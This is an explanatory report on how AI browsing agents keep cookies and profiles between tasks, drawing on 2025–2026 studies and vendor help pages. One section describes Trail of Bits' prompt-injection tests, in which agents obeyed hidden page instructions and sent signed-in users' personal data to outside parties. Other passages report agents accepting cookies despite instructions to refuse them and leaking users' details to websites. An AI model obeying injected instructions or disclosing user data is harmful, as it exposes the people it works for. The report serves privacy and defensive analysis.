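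In 2019 Apple limited cookies written by scripts to seven days. Tracking scripts then moved their identifiers to localStorage, according to WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More*. The trade publication AdExchanger pointed out that localStorage was attractive because it never expired. In 2020 Apple extended the seven-day rule to everything a script can store.

Safari also checks cached files for hidden identifiers, but only files from companies it has classified as able to track people across sites. After seven days, it downloads such a file again, as though for the first time, and compares the two copies. If they differ, as they probably will when the file was made for one particular browser, Safari discards the old copy. An identifier can survive in the cache until then.

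Deleting only some of a site's stored data can therefore fail to prevent identification. Someone who clears the clinic's cookies but leaves its localStorage may find themselves logged out and assume that the site can no longer identify them. On the next visit, a script could read the number still in localStorage and link the browser to its entire old record. Deleting every store at once, or starting from an empty profile, leaves no copy of the number in the browser to restore.

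Partitioning can also cause deletion to miss some data, because a company embedded on 20 websites can have 20 separate stores. A server can send Chrome a request to erase the data it has saved there, but Google notes that the request clears only one partition.

Software faults can also leave data behind. *Chrome Exempts Google Sites From User Site Data Settings* (Tsai, 2020) collects reports by the developer Jeff Johnson that Chrome kept data for Google's own sites, including Search and YouTube, even when set to clear site data on quitting. Google fixed the fault after Johnson's report. In September 2026 he reported a similar problem in Chrome 152 that affected only www.google.com. He reproduced it on two Macs, too few to show how many users it affects.

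### Why a login cookie can replace a password

A tracking cookie tells a website that a browser has returned. A login cookie also gives the browser access to an account.

The clinic's server checks the patient's password, and perhaps a code from their phone, only at login. After that, it usually checks only the session identifier in the cookie, because asking for the password on every page would make the website unusable. Any browser that sends a valid session identifier can therefore open the patient's appointments.

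A login identifier has to be secret as well as unique, and 33 bits would be far too short. If a website had a million open sessions with 33-bit identifiers, about one random guess in 8,600 would open somebody's account. With 128 bits, guessing is impractical, so an attacker has to steal the cookie. Mozilla advises websites to hide sensitive cookies from scripts, which makes them harder to steal, and to give them short lifetimes, which limits how long a stolen one works.

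Attackers who obtain a session cookie can sometimes load it into another browser and access the account, according to TechSpot's *Chrome's new security feature could make stolen session cookies virtually useless* (2026). The Chrome feature is meant to prevent this. It would probably not help if the attacker took control of an agent inside the user's browser, because the cookie would stay in that browser.

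Hiding the cookie from scripts doesn't prevent this either, because the browser sends it automatically whenever the agent opens the clinic's page.

### Missing isolation in AI browsers

Browsers normally limit what one website can do with a user's logins on another. Under the same-origin policy, a script on a shoe shop's page can't read a clinic's page, even if the user has both open. An AI browsing agent can read both pages and carry information from one to the other.

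*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, argues that this lack of isolation removes a protection the web had taken decades to build. The company tested several browsers with built-in agents by hiding instructions in web pages and documents, then asking the agents to do ordinary things, such as summarise a page. Some agents followed the hidden instructions, collected personal information from websites where the user was signed in, and passed it to an outside party. This worked because the browsers automatically used the user's cookies for the agents' requests.

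In another test, an agent silently signed the user in to someone else's account. A user who didn't notice could have entered private information there. Some agents could also add pages to the user's browsing history, so the saved profile might include pages the user didn't choose to visit.

Partitioning doesn't stop any of this, because it restricts only companies embedded in another site's page. The agent opens the clinic's website directly, so the browser correctly sends the clinic's login cookie.

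Trail of Bits compares these attacks to cross-site request forgery, an older type of attack in which one website causes the browser to send a request to another with the user's cookies attached. Its main long-term proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The software would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation:

- If the list is empty, the agent can open any address.
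- If it contains one origin, the agent can send requests only to that origin.
- If it contains several, the agent can't send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

The rule is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model recognising a malicious instruction. The shoe shop's page could still mislead the agent, but the agent couldn't then open the clinic's website. Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible when designers implement it well, but the basic version would block many of the tasks people want agents for. An agent that had read one shoe shop's prices couldn't open a second shop's page in the same conversation. It also couldn't open any results after a web search, because they contain text from many origins. A practical version would need exceptions, and each could give an attacker a way through.

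The company also points to CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that divides the work between two models. One plans the task using only the user's request, and the other reads untrusted pages but can't take actions. The software tracks where each piece of information came from and checks whether a given recipient may receive it. This could let a browsing tool compare prices across several shops while preventing any of them from receiving the clinic's data, but CaMeL is still a research project.

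Trail of Bits did not name the products it tested, so users can't tell from the article whether their own browser was affected or has since been fixed. It says the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and agree with the vendor on when to publish it. The argument about cookies is easier to assess because it follows from how logins work and applies to any agent that shares the user's signed-in browser.

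Developers could adopt one of Trail of Bits' short-term proposals now by running the agent in a separate browser without access to the user's cookies, history or site storage. The agent would start without the user's logins, so the company suggests asking the user to sign in again there when a task requires it. A bookkeeper could sign in to only the accounting software, so a malicious page that took control of the agent could reach that account but not the bookkeeper's email or bank.

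## Tests of whether AI browsing tools reuse a profile

A website can use stored data to link two of an agent's tasks only if the tool kept its profile in between. Users can't easily check this, especially with a remote browser. Researchers can test for it by sending the agent to a website they control, starting a new task, and looking for data left over from the first visit. Ukani and colleagues published the most detailed test of this kind in December 2025, as part of a wider study of eight AI browsing tools.

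### The eight tools and the counting rule

Three of the tools used remote browsers: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Google's research prototype Project Mariner, and Director, made by the browser-hosting company Browserbase. Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, is a complete browser that runs on the user's device and is meant to replace their usual one. Amazon's Nova Act and the open-source Browser Use also ran locally. The other two tools were Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, an extension now called Claude in Chrome, and Claude Computer Use, which controls a whole desktop. The researchers ran Claude Computer Use with Firefox in a container, an isolated software environment.

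The researchers made 15 measurements of each tool, covering its components, its defences against dangerous websites, cross-site tracking, its answers to pop-up requests, and leaks of personal information. They counted 30 privacy concerns, including seven in Director and at least two in each of the other tools.

A risk counted as a concern only if the user would not face it in the browser underneath the tool. Tools that run on Chromium were compared with ordinary Chrome, since few people use Chromium itself. It is sensible not to count Chrome's existing weaknesses against AI tools, but this makes the totals a poor guide to how much a tool stores. Chrome keeps cookies and history too, so a tool that does the same adds no concern. Claude for Chrome, which works in a browser that may hold years of the user's data, had only two concerns. By contrast, seven of the 30 concerns were for sending page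 content to a model on a company's servers, which an ordinary browser does not do.

Two of the paper's authors, Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and Peter Snyder, also have a competing interest because they work for Brave, which makes a browser that competes with Comet and Chrome. Their coauthors Alisha Ukani and Hamed Haddadi are at the University of California, San Diego, and Imperial College London, respectively. CyberInsider reports that Brave has begun testing its own AI browsing mode, which runs in an isolated profile. Brave therefore benefits if its rivals look careless with stored data. This matters little when the question is simply whether a cookie came back, but it could matter more for what the researchers chose to measure and what they called a concern.

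### How the profile test worked

The researchers read the providers' documentation and source code where they could, and built a test website to check what each tool actually kept.

On the first visit, the website prompted the agent to click a link to another domain, which sent the browser straight back. The test page then displayed a link to the page the browser had just visited, and this link should now have the colour of a visited link. The test page also stored the current time in a cookie, localStorage and IndexedDB. Finally, it loaded an image and treated a load time under 5 milliseconds as a sign of a cached copy.

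The researchers then started a new task and sent the agent back to the test website without the detour. They did this immediately and again an hour later, because they had noticed that Project Mariner took a while to save its profile. They recorded a tool as keeping profile state if any stored time came back, the link still looked visited, or the image seemed to come from the cache.

Four tools kept some state by default: Comet, ChatGPT Agent, Project Mariner and Director. ChatGPT Agent kept only cookies. Of the four, only Director neither disclosed the saved state to users nor let them delete it, which the researchers considered a concern. The table compares these findings with the study's results on partitioning and cookie banners.

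| Tool | Where the browser ran | Among the four that kept state by default | Partitioning of stored data | Response to a cookie banner that withheld the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Provider's servers | Yes, cookies only | No weaker than the browser underneath | Accepted all cookies |
| Comet | User's device | Yes | No weaker than the browser underneath | Blocked the banner |
| Project Mariner | Provider's servers | Yes | Stronger than Chrome | Told the user it would accept |
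| Director | Provider's servers | Yes, with no notice or deletion | No weaker than the browser underneath | Rejected all cookies |
| Browser Use | User's device | No | Weaker than Chrome | Accepted all cookies |
| Nova Act | User's device | No | Weaker than Chrome | Accepted all cookies |
| Claude Computer Use | Container with Firefox | No | No weaker than the browser underneath | Accepted all cookies |
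| Claude for Chrome | User's own Chrome | No | No weaker than the browser underneath | Rejected all cookies |

ChatGPT Agent keeps only cookies between sessions, but a cookie is enough for a website to recognize a returning user and usually enough to keep them signed in. The main privacy benefit is that no copy survives in localStorage or IndexedDB that a website could use to restore a deleted cookie.

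### How reliable the signs are

The stored times are strong evidence that the tool reuses a profile. If the test page writes a time during one task and reads the same time during the next, the browser must have kept it.

The link colour is also good evidence that a tool kept its history, but it does not show that one website could detect visits to another. The agent clicked the link on the test website, and the same website displayed it again later. Chrome colours a link in that situation even with its newer, partitioned history.

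Director may have had a more serious problem because its browser was 16 major versions out of date when the researchers checked it on 19 September 2025. It was running Chromium 124, which predates Chrome's partitioning of visited links. If Director's saved state included visited links, other websites could probably have tested for them. The researchers did not report checking this. Director had a current version of Chromium by 13 November.

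Load time is the weakest sign, especially with a remote browser, which may be close enough to the test server to download a new image within 5 milliseconds. Because any one sign was enough to list a tool, a fast download could in theory have put one on the list by mistake. This is unlikely for ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Project Mariner, whose providers told users about the saved state, according to the study. The finding about Director depends more on the test, and the published results do not list which signs Director showed.

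The test was also short. It shows that state lasted between tasks up to an hour apart, but not whether it would last a week or a month. A tool that took more than an hour to save its profile would have passed.

Browser state can remain even when the table says "No" for a tool. Claude for Chrome works in the user's everyday browser, which keeps cookies after a task whatever the extension does. The study is not entirely consistent about which tools keep state. In a separate experiment, meant for tools that reuse a profile by default, the researchers saved a fictional person's password and address in the browser to see whether the agent would give them to a website. The results cover Comet, Claude for Chrome and Claude Computer Use, but the last two are not among the four tools the study lists as keeping state. The list probably leaves out tools that use whatever browser the user gives them.

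None of the three agents disclosed the saved password or address, but the experiment tested only saved data in the browser's autofill settings, not what an agent might read in a signed-in account. Agents were less careful with what users told them in conversation. Director gave websites the fictional person's email address, postcode and login details from an earlier message, even when the task did not require them.

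### What the companies were told

Ukani and colleagues reported 13 problems to the companies and published a list with the outcomes. Four of the problems concerned Director: leaks of personal information, missing warnings about phishing sites, missing warnings about invalid security certificates, and an outdated browser. They reported these on 26 October 2025, and the list marks all of them as dismissed the next day.

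The saved profile is not on the list, so the dismissals do not show what Browserbase thinks of it. The company may never have received a report about it. Browserbase updated the outdated browser despite dismissing that finding, and it could have changed how Director handles saved profiles in the same way, without announcing it.

The list also omits the two partitioning concerns. By early December 2025, Perplexity had fixed the one problem reported in Comet, a lack of phishing warnings, which was unrelated to stored data. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don’t always respect your privacy choices* repeats the finding about Director's profile but adds no second test or comment from the company.

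### Partitioning in the eight tools

The researchers separately tested whether each tool partitioned stored data. They used a public test website maintained by DuckDuckGo, which makes a search engine and a browser. The site stores 21 kinds of data, both as the site the user is visiting and as a third party embedded in another site, then checks which kinds it can read in the other role.

Nova Act and Browser Use separated only the data that Chromium separates by default, which is less than Chrome separates. Browser Use did this even when it ran the user's own copy of Chrome, so users who rely on Chrome's protections would not get all of them.

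The practical effect is probably modest, because an advertiser can already recognise the browser across websites by its third-party cookies, unless the user or tool blocks them. Nova Act and Browser Use also did not keep their profiles by default, so an advertiser could follow either agent between websites during one task, but the identifier would normally disappear before the next.

Project Mariner kept its profile between sessions but partitioned third-party cookies. For someone who wants to stay signed in without being tracked across the web, this is better than a disposable profile with weak partitioning.

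The 21 kinds of data included cached images and fonts. The researchers found no concerns with these, because every tool separated its caches at least as well as its underlying browser. Under the study's counting rule, this means the tools did not weaken the browsers' protection, which may still have been incomplete.

Comet also reduced tracking by blocking all the analytics and error-monitoring files on a test page. The other tools blocked no more than an ordinary copy of Chrome. A tracker that never loads can't store anything in the profile, so blocking could prevent some visits from being linked even though Comet keeps its state. Comet's filter uses a library developed by Brave, where two of the paper's authors work.

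The researchers also found that, on Linux, Nova Act and Browser Use turned off encryption for passwords saved in Chromium, which would make the passwords easier to read for anyone who obtained the profile's files. Amazon added a warning to Nova Act's documentation, and Browser Use's developers removed the setting before the researchers reported it.

### Cookie banners and storage requests

An agent can also add to the profile by accepting cookies that its user would have refused. Ukani and colleagues tested this by asking each agent to find the cheapest pair of shoes in a fictional shop, where one product page had a cookie banner with buttons to accept or reject all cookies. In one version the banner left the page readable, in another it covered the text, and in a third the product information didn't load until the agent made a choice.

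Four tools accepted all cookies at least once. Claude Computer Use, ChatGPT Agent, and Browser Use when running Chrome did so only in the third version. Nova Act also accepted them when the banner merely covered the text. ChatGPT Agent's acceptance surprised the researchers because it can read a page's source code and could have found the price there without touching the banner.

When Browser Use ran Chromium instead, it accepted cookies in all three versions because it loads an extension called "I still don't care about cookies", which removes cookie banners by accepting the cookies. The model did not make this choice, so the extension could accept cookies even if a user told the model to refuse them all.

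Comet blocked the banners before they appeared, so it recorded no preference. Project Mariner gave users a chance to step in, either by telling them it would accept (according to the study's table) or by asking them what to do (according to its text).

ChatGPT Agent was the only tool in the study that both saved cookies by default and accepted them without asking the user, so a tracking cookie from one task could still be there in the next.

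In a later experiment, *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents accept cookies. They ran 24,120 trials with Browser Use and six language models on mock websites, each with a banner that blocked the page. Without privacy instructions, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they responded to the banner. When the researchers told them to deny all cookies, the rate fell to 14.4%.

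When told to deny cookies, Claude Sonnet 4 still accepted them in 1.8% of trials and GPT-4o-mini in 46.7%. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current tools. When agents had no instructions, highlighting the decline button reduced acceptance from 92% on the plain banner to 62%. The overall figures also include banners with no decline button, which agents without instructions always accepted. Telling an agent to refuse cookies will usually work, but users can't rely on it.

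Ukani and colleagues also tested the Storage Access API, which lets embedded content request its unpartitioned cookies. Their detailed results show that Comet, Nova Act, Claude for Chrome and Claude Computer Use granted this access automatically, although they put the number at five in the text. Browser Use refused automatically. Project Mariner ignored the request when it could and asked the user when the page required an answer. The researchers did not count automatic approval as a concern because they attributed it to the underlying browser. Either way, it lets an embedded company recognise a user who expects partitioning to prevent that.

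### Later tests of saved cookies

No published study has repeated the whole profile test, but one has independently checked part of it. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six agents to websites that gave each new visitor a cookie with an identifier. The agents made more than 1,000 visits between 28 January and 24 February 2026. The study mainly examined how websites can detect agents, but its records also show which agents returned a cookie from an earlier visit.

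ChatGPT Agent reused cookies between sessions, while Browser Use started fresh by default. Both results agree with the earlier study. The team ran ChatGPT Agent on three dates over almost two weeks, so its cookies may have lasted far longer than the hour that Ukani and colleagues checked. However, the results do not separate the visits by date.

Two agents that were not in the earlier study also reused cookies. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can control the browser and other programs on the user's computer, did so consistently. This was expected because the researchers ran it in the user's own Chrome. Skyvern, which ran on remote browsers, returned both old and new identifiers. Crawl4AI, a tool for collecting web content, started with new ones.

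For Claude for Chrome, at least one identifier from the agent's visits also appeared in visits that the researchers had made by hand. A website with that cookie could tell that the agent and the person were using the same browser. This suggests that the extension's absence from the earlier list of four is not a sign of privacy.

These results cover only cookies. The test websites had caching turned off, and the team did not check whether localStorage or visited links survived. The team also did not test Comet, Project Mariner or Director, the other three tools on the list.

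### Audits of what the provider remembers

Other audits from 2026 looked at what AI tools can see and remember but did not test the browser's stores. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with AI features in January and February. All seven could read pages as the signed-in user sees them. In ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the agent could do so only after the user switched it to a "logged in" state. That setting then persisted, so a user who turned it on for one task might unintentionally leave it on for later ones.

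An agent may read a personalised page only because the user has already opened it, so this does not prove that the tool keeps a profile between tasks. The study gives better evidence that providers keep records on their side. All the browsers except Claude for Chrome saved conversations with the agent to the user's account. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional person called Alice liked. It correctly listed seven, drawing on earlier conversations and pages from several websites. Clearing Comet's cookies would probably not have erased that memory.

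*FORGETMENOT*, an audit published in November 2026, focuses on this kind of memory in five commercial AI agents. The researchers logged in to each test account by hand, and their software then reused the saved session cookies to run the conversations unattended.

### Which of the tested products remain

These tools change quickly, so the 2025 results may not describe what people use now. At least four of the eight tools still worked in 2026. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) completed 1,000 trials with each of ChatGPT Agent, Comet, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use. It left out Project Mariner because that tool was still in beta and could not finish the study's tasks.

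Claude for Chrome was a preview for some paying subscribers when Ukani and colleagues tested it. Anthropic announced its general release in August 2026, according to the references in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026). Many more people may therefore be using an agent whose cookies are mixed with their own.

None of these later studies tested Nova Act, Claude Computer Use or Director. The only published evidence on Director's saved profile dates from autumn 2025, so it doesn't show whether Browserbase has since added a way for users to delete the profile.

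## How consumer AI browsing tools keep state between tasks

By late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each let an agent browse in either the user's everyday browser or one with a separate profile. The software sometimes selects the browser automatically.

The main evidence about current products comes from their makers' help pages, which describe how a tool is meant to behave. Independent tests of saved profiles mostly cover versions from 2025 and early 2026.

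### Signing in through ChatGPT's cloud browser

ChatGPT's cloud browser is a remote browser for ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks. OpenAI offers the browser on most paid plans. Users don't have to select it, because ChatGPT chooses between the browser and a connected app, which can often complete the task without opening a website.

In July 2026, OpenAI told users that a task would stop if a website required them to sign in. The company added a way to sign in the following month. If a user asks ChatGPT to compare the tariffs available in their electricity account, the process now works like this:

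1. ChatGPT asks for permission to open the electricity company's website, unless the user has already allowed it or chosen a looser setting.
2. At the login page, the agent pauses. A second model checks the request, and the place where the password will go, for signs of phishing.
3. The user checks the website's address and a preview of the login page, then types a username, password and any security code into OpenAI's form.
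4. The form sends the username and password straight to the remote browser, so the model can't see them. The electricity company checks them and sends back a session cookie.
5. The browser saves the cookie, and ChatGPT continues with the task.
6. In a later task, the browser sends the cookie again, and the user doesn't have to log in.

The electricity company decides when the login expires, and OpenAI gives no limit of its own.

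The form protects the password but not the contents of the account, because the agent has to read the user's tariff to compare it with others. If the agent gets stuck, the user can take direct control of the cloud browser, but OpenAI gives its assurance about passwords only for the form, not for passwords typed this way.

In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (August 2026), a reviewer signed in to two websites on an iPhone and could then use both logins from a Mac. One of the websites required the reviewer to take control and solve several CAPTCHAs, and some other websites blocked the login. Users have a strong reason to keep a session when logging in is this difficult.

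ChatGPT Agent saved only cookies in the 2025 tests. The cloud browser may save more, because OpenAI now lists "browser data" alongside cookies, and that term could include localStorage and IndexedDB.

### ChatGPT's desktop browser and Chrome extension

The ChatGPT desktop app has its own browser, which runs on the user's computer. It does not use the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* notes that users may therefore have to sign in again to websites they have already signed in to in Chrome.

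This browser has many features of an ordinary one, including extensions, autofill and a password manager, so its profile can contain much more than login cookies. The user and the agent share the window, so if the user reads the news there between tasks, those visits go into the same profile as the agent's.

The Chrome extension works in the user's existing Chrome profile. In *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI recommends it for websites that need the user's logins, such as Gmail or LinkedIn. Chrome puts the agent's tabs in a separate group, but they use the same cookies as the rest of the profile. According to OpenAI's Chrome Web Store listing, *ChatGPT*, the extension also works in other Chromium-based browsers, including Edge.

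The extension needs the user's permission each time it uses the browsing history, and users can't grant that permission permanently. This limit is sensible because the history can include visits from other devices where the user has signed in to Chrome. Without it, a task on a work laptop could draw on what the user read on their phone.

ChatGPT may suggest moving a task from the desktop browser to Chrome when the extension could use an existing login. This saves the user from logging in again, but it also moves the task from a separate profile to the user's everyday profile.

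### Gemini Spark's local and remote browsers

Gemini Spark is Google's agent for long-running and scheduled tasks. On 30 July, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) announced that the agent could use people's logged-in accounts and saved passwords through their own Chrome, starting in the United States.

Chrome asks for permission before it first connects to Spark, and Spark asks for confirmation before each task that involves browsing. Spark can then access any website where the user is already signed in. If a login has expired, Google Password Manager can sign in again with the user's permission. Google says the password manager does not share passwords with Gemini, and users can withdraw permission for individual websites.

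Spark can also use a remote browser. By default, it saves cookies there for later tasks, including cookies that keep the user signed in, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. Google may delete this data automatically to protect the user's privacy, but it doesn't say when, so users can't rely on a login either lasting until a later task or being deleted before it.

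If the user shuts their laptop halfway through booking a flight, Spark might finish the booking in the remote browser. Google describes the remote browser as a new one rather than a copy of the user's Chrome, so the user's cookies presumably stay on the laptop.

The airline then sees a browser it doesn't recognise, or one it knows only from earlier remote tasks. If the user takes over to sign in, the airline can connect the two browsers through the account. The user also has a saved login on Google's servers, although they may have meant to use only the one on their laptop.

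Google says that if the user clicks Stop in Chrome's side panel, Gemini will look for another way to continue, which may mean using the remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click Stop in Spark's text box.

Spark can also repeat a task on a schedule, such as every morning at eight. If the remote browser keeps its cookies, each website it visits can recognise it as the same browser every day, even if the user is asleep.

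### Claude's built-in browser and Chrome extension

Until August 2026, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could operate a browser only through the Claude in Chrome extension. Anthropic then added a separate browser to the desktop app, announced in *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*. The extension remained the default for people who already used it, and the built-in browser became the default for everyone else.

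The Claude in Chrome extension acts "using your existing logins", according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Cowork's built-in browser starts without those logins. Once the user signs in to a website there, Claude can use that login in later tasks on the same computer, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers, but this browser runs in the desktop app, so the app has to be open even if the user gives instructions from a phone.

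Users can also copy cookies from their everyday browser instead of signing in to each website again. At the August launch, Anthropic said that the import left out banking, email and single sign-on sites (which let people use one login for many services) unless the user chose to include them. By 25 November, its help page described every site as selected by default, leaving the user to deselect any unwanted ones. The import screen labels the sensitive sites and lists them first, but a user who confirms the list without reading it copies the cookies for every site.

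The import also lets a website treat both browsers as one until it issues a new identifier, because a copied cookie contains the same identifier as the original. An advertising company could also connect the browsers if its cookies are among those copied. Anthropic tells administrators that imported cookies and site data stay until they expire or someone clears them. Organisations can turn the import off.

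If the user's preferred browser isn't available, Claude tells them and continues in the other one. A user who chose the built-in browser to keep Claude away from their own cookies could find it working in their Chrome. If the user asked for a particular browser by name, Claude asks before switching.

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes a trial feature for Macs that uses the password manager 1Password for new logins in Chrome. The user approves each request with a fingerprint or face scan, and 1Password fills in the password without showing it to Claude. OpenAI's form and Google's password manager provide similar protection.

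### Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet

Microsoft moved its agent into the user's own browser. Windows Latest's *Microsoft Edge Copilot takeover* (October 2025) reported that Copilot's agent had run in a remote browser that held no information about the user, and that Microsoft was testing a setting to give Copilot access to the Edge profile. Jungco's *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the company retired Copilot Mode, its separate trial of AI browsing, and built most of the features into Edge.

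The current agent, Browse with Copilot, works in the user's open Edge window. According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the agent uses the same cookies as the user, so it is automatically signed in wherever the user is. To avoid this, Microsoft suggests either deleting all cookies first or starting with a new browser profile. A new profile is probably better, since deleting every cookie also signs the user out everywhere, but the new profile will also collect cookies if the user keeps it for later tasks.

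Copilot can't use Edge's saved passwords, autofill data or payment details while browsing, but it inherits some website permissions. If the user has allowed a website to use their location or camera, the website still has that permission when Copilot opens it, but Edge suspends the permission while Copilot clicks or scrolls on the page.

If someone uses Perplexity's Comet as their main browser, the agent and the user share one profile. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet*, a security assessment for organisations, warns that Comet can access all the browser's cookies and session tokens. TechSpot's *Comet* says that passwords and payment cards stay on the user's device, while some page content goes through Perplexity's servers.

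Amazon has sued Perplexity over this kind of access. The blog Educated Guesswork quotes a passage in which Amazon objects that Comet can act inside customers' password-protected accounts. The lawsuit is about whether Perplexity may do this, not how long Comet stores cookies, but it shows that online shops also care whose login an agent uses.

*Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser*, from November 2025, reports that Comet users can block the agent on particular websites or turn it off completely.

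### The tools compared

Companies often revise their help pages and leave many of them undated. For undated pages, the table gives a date when the description was current. "None mentioned" means the company's help page describes no such mode, though one may exist.

| Tool | Profile | What it keeps by default | How long | Logged-out or private mode | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Separate, on OpenAI's servers | Cookies, browser data and logins | Until they expire or the user clears them | None mentioned | OpenAI, about October 2026 |
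| ChatGPT desktop browser | Separate, on the user's computer | Cookies, logins and history | No limit given; the user can clear them | None mentioned | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| ChatGPT Chrome extension | The user's own | Whatever Chrome normally keeps | Chrome's usual limits | None mentioned | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Gemini Spark, local | The user's own | Whatever Chrome normally keeps | Chrome's usual limits | None mentioned | Google, August 2026 |
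| Gemini Spark, remote | Separate, on Google's servers | Cookies and logins | Until the user or Google deletes them | None mentioned | Google, August 2026 |
| Claude in Chrome | The user's own | Whatever Chrome normally keeps | Chrome's usual limits | None mentioned | Anthropic, 24 November 2026 |
| Claude's built-in browser | Separate, on the user's computer | Logins, plus any cookies the user imports | Imported cookies stay until they expire or someone clears them | None mentioned | Anthropic, 25 November 2026 |
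| Browse with Copilot | The user's own | Whatever Edge normally keeps | Edge's usual limits | Microsoft suggests a new profile | Microsoft, August 2026 |
| Comet | The user's own, if Comet is their main browser | Saved state, according to the 2025 tests | Unclear | Unclear | United Nations University, undated |

The evidence for Comet is the weakest in the table because it comes from third-party reports and an older test. None of the companies specifies a fixed number of days after which it deletes an agent's cookies.

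### Logged-out and private modes

A logged-out mode keeps the agent out of the user's accounts, but sites can still easily recognise the agent by its cookies. A private mode discards cookies and history when the session ends.

OpenAI's former browser, ChatGPT Atlas, let users run its agent logged in or logged out, and had incognito windows that did not link browsing to their ChatGPT account, according to *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working and directed users to the desktop app and the Chrome extension. *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser has closed and tells former users to sign in to their websites again elsewhere.

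Atlas let users keep their logins in the browser and still run a task with a logged-out agent. The desktop app's browser partly replaces that option. The agent has no access to an account until the user signs in there, but the login then stays for later tasks.

Microsoft has normally left Copilot out of Edge's private windows, called InPrivate. Windows Report's *Microsoft Quietly tests Copilot in Edge InPrivate Browsing Mode* found the Copilot button there in a test version of Edge. Copilot could summarise a page and did not save the conversation. The report describes only questions about pages, so it doesn't show whether the agent could also click and type in a private window.

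Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* describes an optional Firefox assistant that draws on the user's activity in ordinary windows but not in private ones. Smart Window is more of an assistant for reading and searching than a browser agent, but the same rule would work well for an agent. People already know what a private window is for, and they could use one for a medical appointment without clearing anything afterwards.

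### How each arrangement affects linkage

A shared profile lets websites connect the agent's visits with the user's own, as Fayolle and colleagues found with Claude in Chrome. If the user bought boots from a shop last winter and the agent uses the same profile to look for running shoes there, the shop can use its old cookie to recognise a returning customer.

An advertising company may also be able to track the user's own browsing for months using a cookie that the agent accepted during a two-minute task.

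With a separate profile, a website can link the agent's tasks only to one another, unless something else identifies the user. The shoe shop can tell that the same agent came back in spring, but its cookies don't show that the agent works for the person who bought the boots.

A remote profile can link more tasks than a profile stored on one computer. A person's phone and laptop would normally appear to a website as two browsers. In the MacStories test, tasks from both devices used the same cloud browser, so they would appear to come from one returning visitor. Claude's built-in browser keeps its logins on one computer, so a second computer would have a different profile.

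Signing in removes much of the benefit of a separate profile. If the user signs in to the shoe shop from both browsers, the shop can combine the two histories under one account. A separate profile still helps on every website where the agent doesn't sign in, and it prevents an advertising company from matching the two browsers by cookie alone.

Separate browser profiles work best for anonymous tasks such as comparing prices, and matter least for tasks such as updating accounting records, which identify the user anyway. A user could choose a browser for each task on this basis. But Spark can move a task to another browser when a laptop closes, and Claude can do so when the preferred browser isn't available, so the user may need to check afterwards which profile the task used.

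## How developer platforms save and reuse browser profiles

Many browser agents work inside other companies' products, such as a bookkeeping app that collects invoices from suppliers' websites. Developers of these products usually rely on a platform that supplies the automation software, rents out remote browsers, or does both, and that lets them choose what to save after each run. The person whose accounts the agent uses may never have heard of the platform.

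### From an empty profile to a saved login

On most of these platforms, saving a profile takes four steps:

1. The developer creates a profile, either empty or with state copied from another browser.
2. At the start of a run, the platform loads the profile into a browser.
3. During the run, websites add and change cookies and other data. The agent or a person may also sign in to an account.
4. At the end, the platform saves the changed state for the next run or discards the changes.

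A local browser can keep its profile in a folder on the developer's computer, so new cookies stay there until something deletes them. Remote platforms more often store a snapshot of the profile and give each browser a copy. The snapshot changes only if the platform saves the browser's copy over it, so a developer can load a profile many times without altering it.

Websites can still recognise an agent that loads a profile this way. Suppose the bookkeeping app saves a snapshot after the agent signs in to a supplier's website, then loads it every night and discards the changes. Each run begins with the same cookies, so the supplier can link the runs. Discarding the changes does keep the profile from collecting new identifiers, such as an advertising cookie from a page the agent opened once.

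### Defaults on six platforms

Playwright MCP connects language models to Playwright, Microsoft's open-source software for automating browsers. By default, it saves the browser profile. According to Playwright's *Profile & State*, cookies, localStorage and logins carry over between sessions, and each project folder automatically gets its own profile. A developer who builds a shopping agent in one folder and a clinic agent in another has two separate sets of cookies. In isolated mode, the browser writes nothing to disk and starts with an empty profile unless the developer gives it a file of saved logins.

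By default, Playwright's command-line tool loses its cookies when the browser closes, while Playwright MCP keeps them. A developer who switches from the command-line tool to Playwright MCP could start leaving logins on disk without realising it.

Stagehand, an open-source automation library from Browserbase, also starts with a temporary profile when it runs a local browser. It deletes this profile when the browser shuts down, but keeps any profile folder the developer has chosen. This default is safer than Playwright MCP's because a developer who forgets about the setting only has to log in again, rather than leaving an account signed in.

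Each session on Browserbase's remote browsers starts with an empty profile. To reuse state, the developer creates what Browserbase calls a Context and supplies its ID when starting a session. The developer must also turn on saving for that session, or the Context stays as it was.

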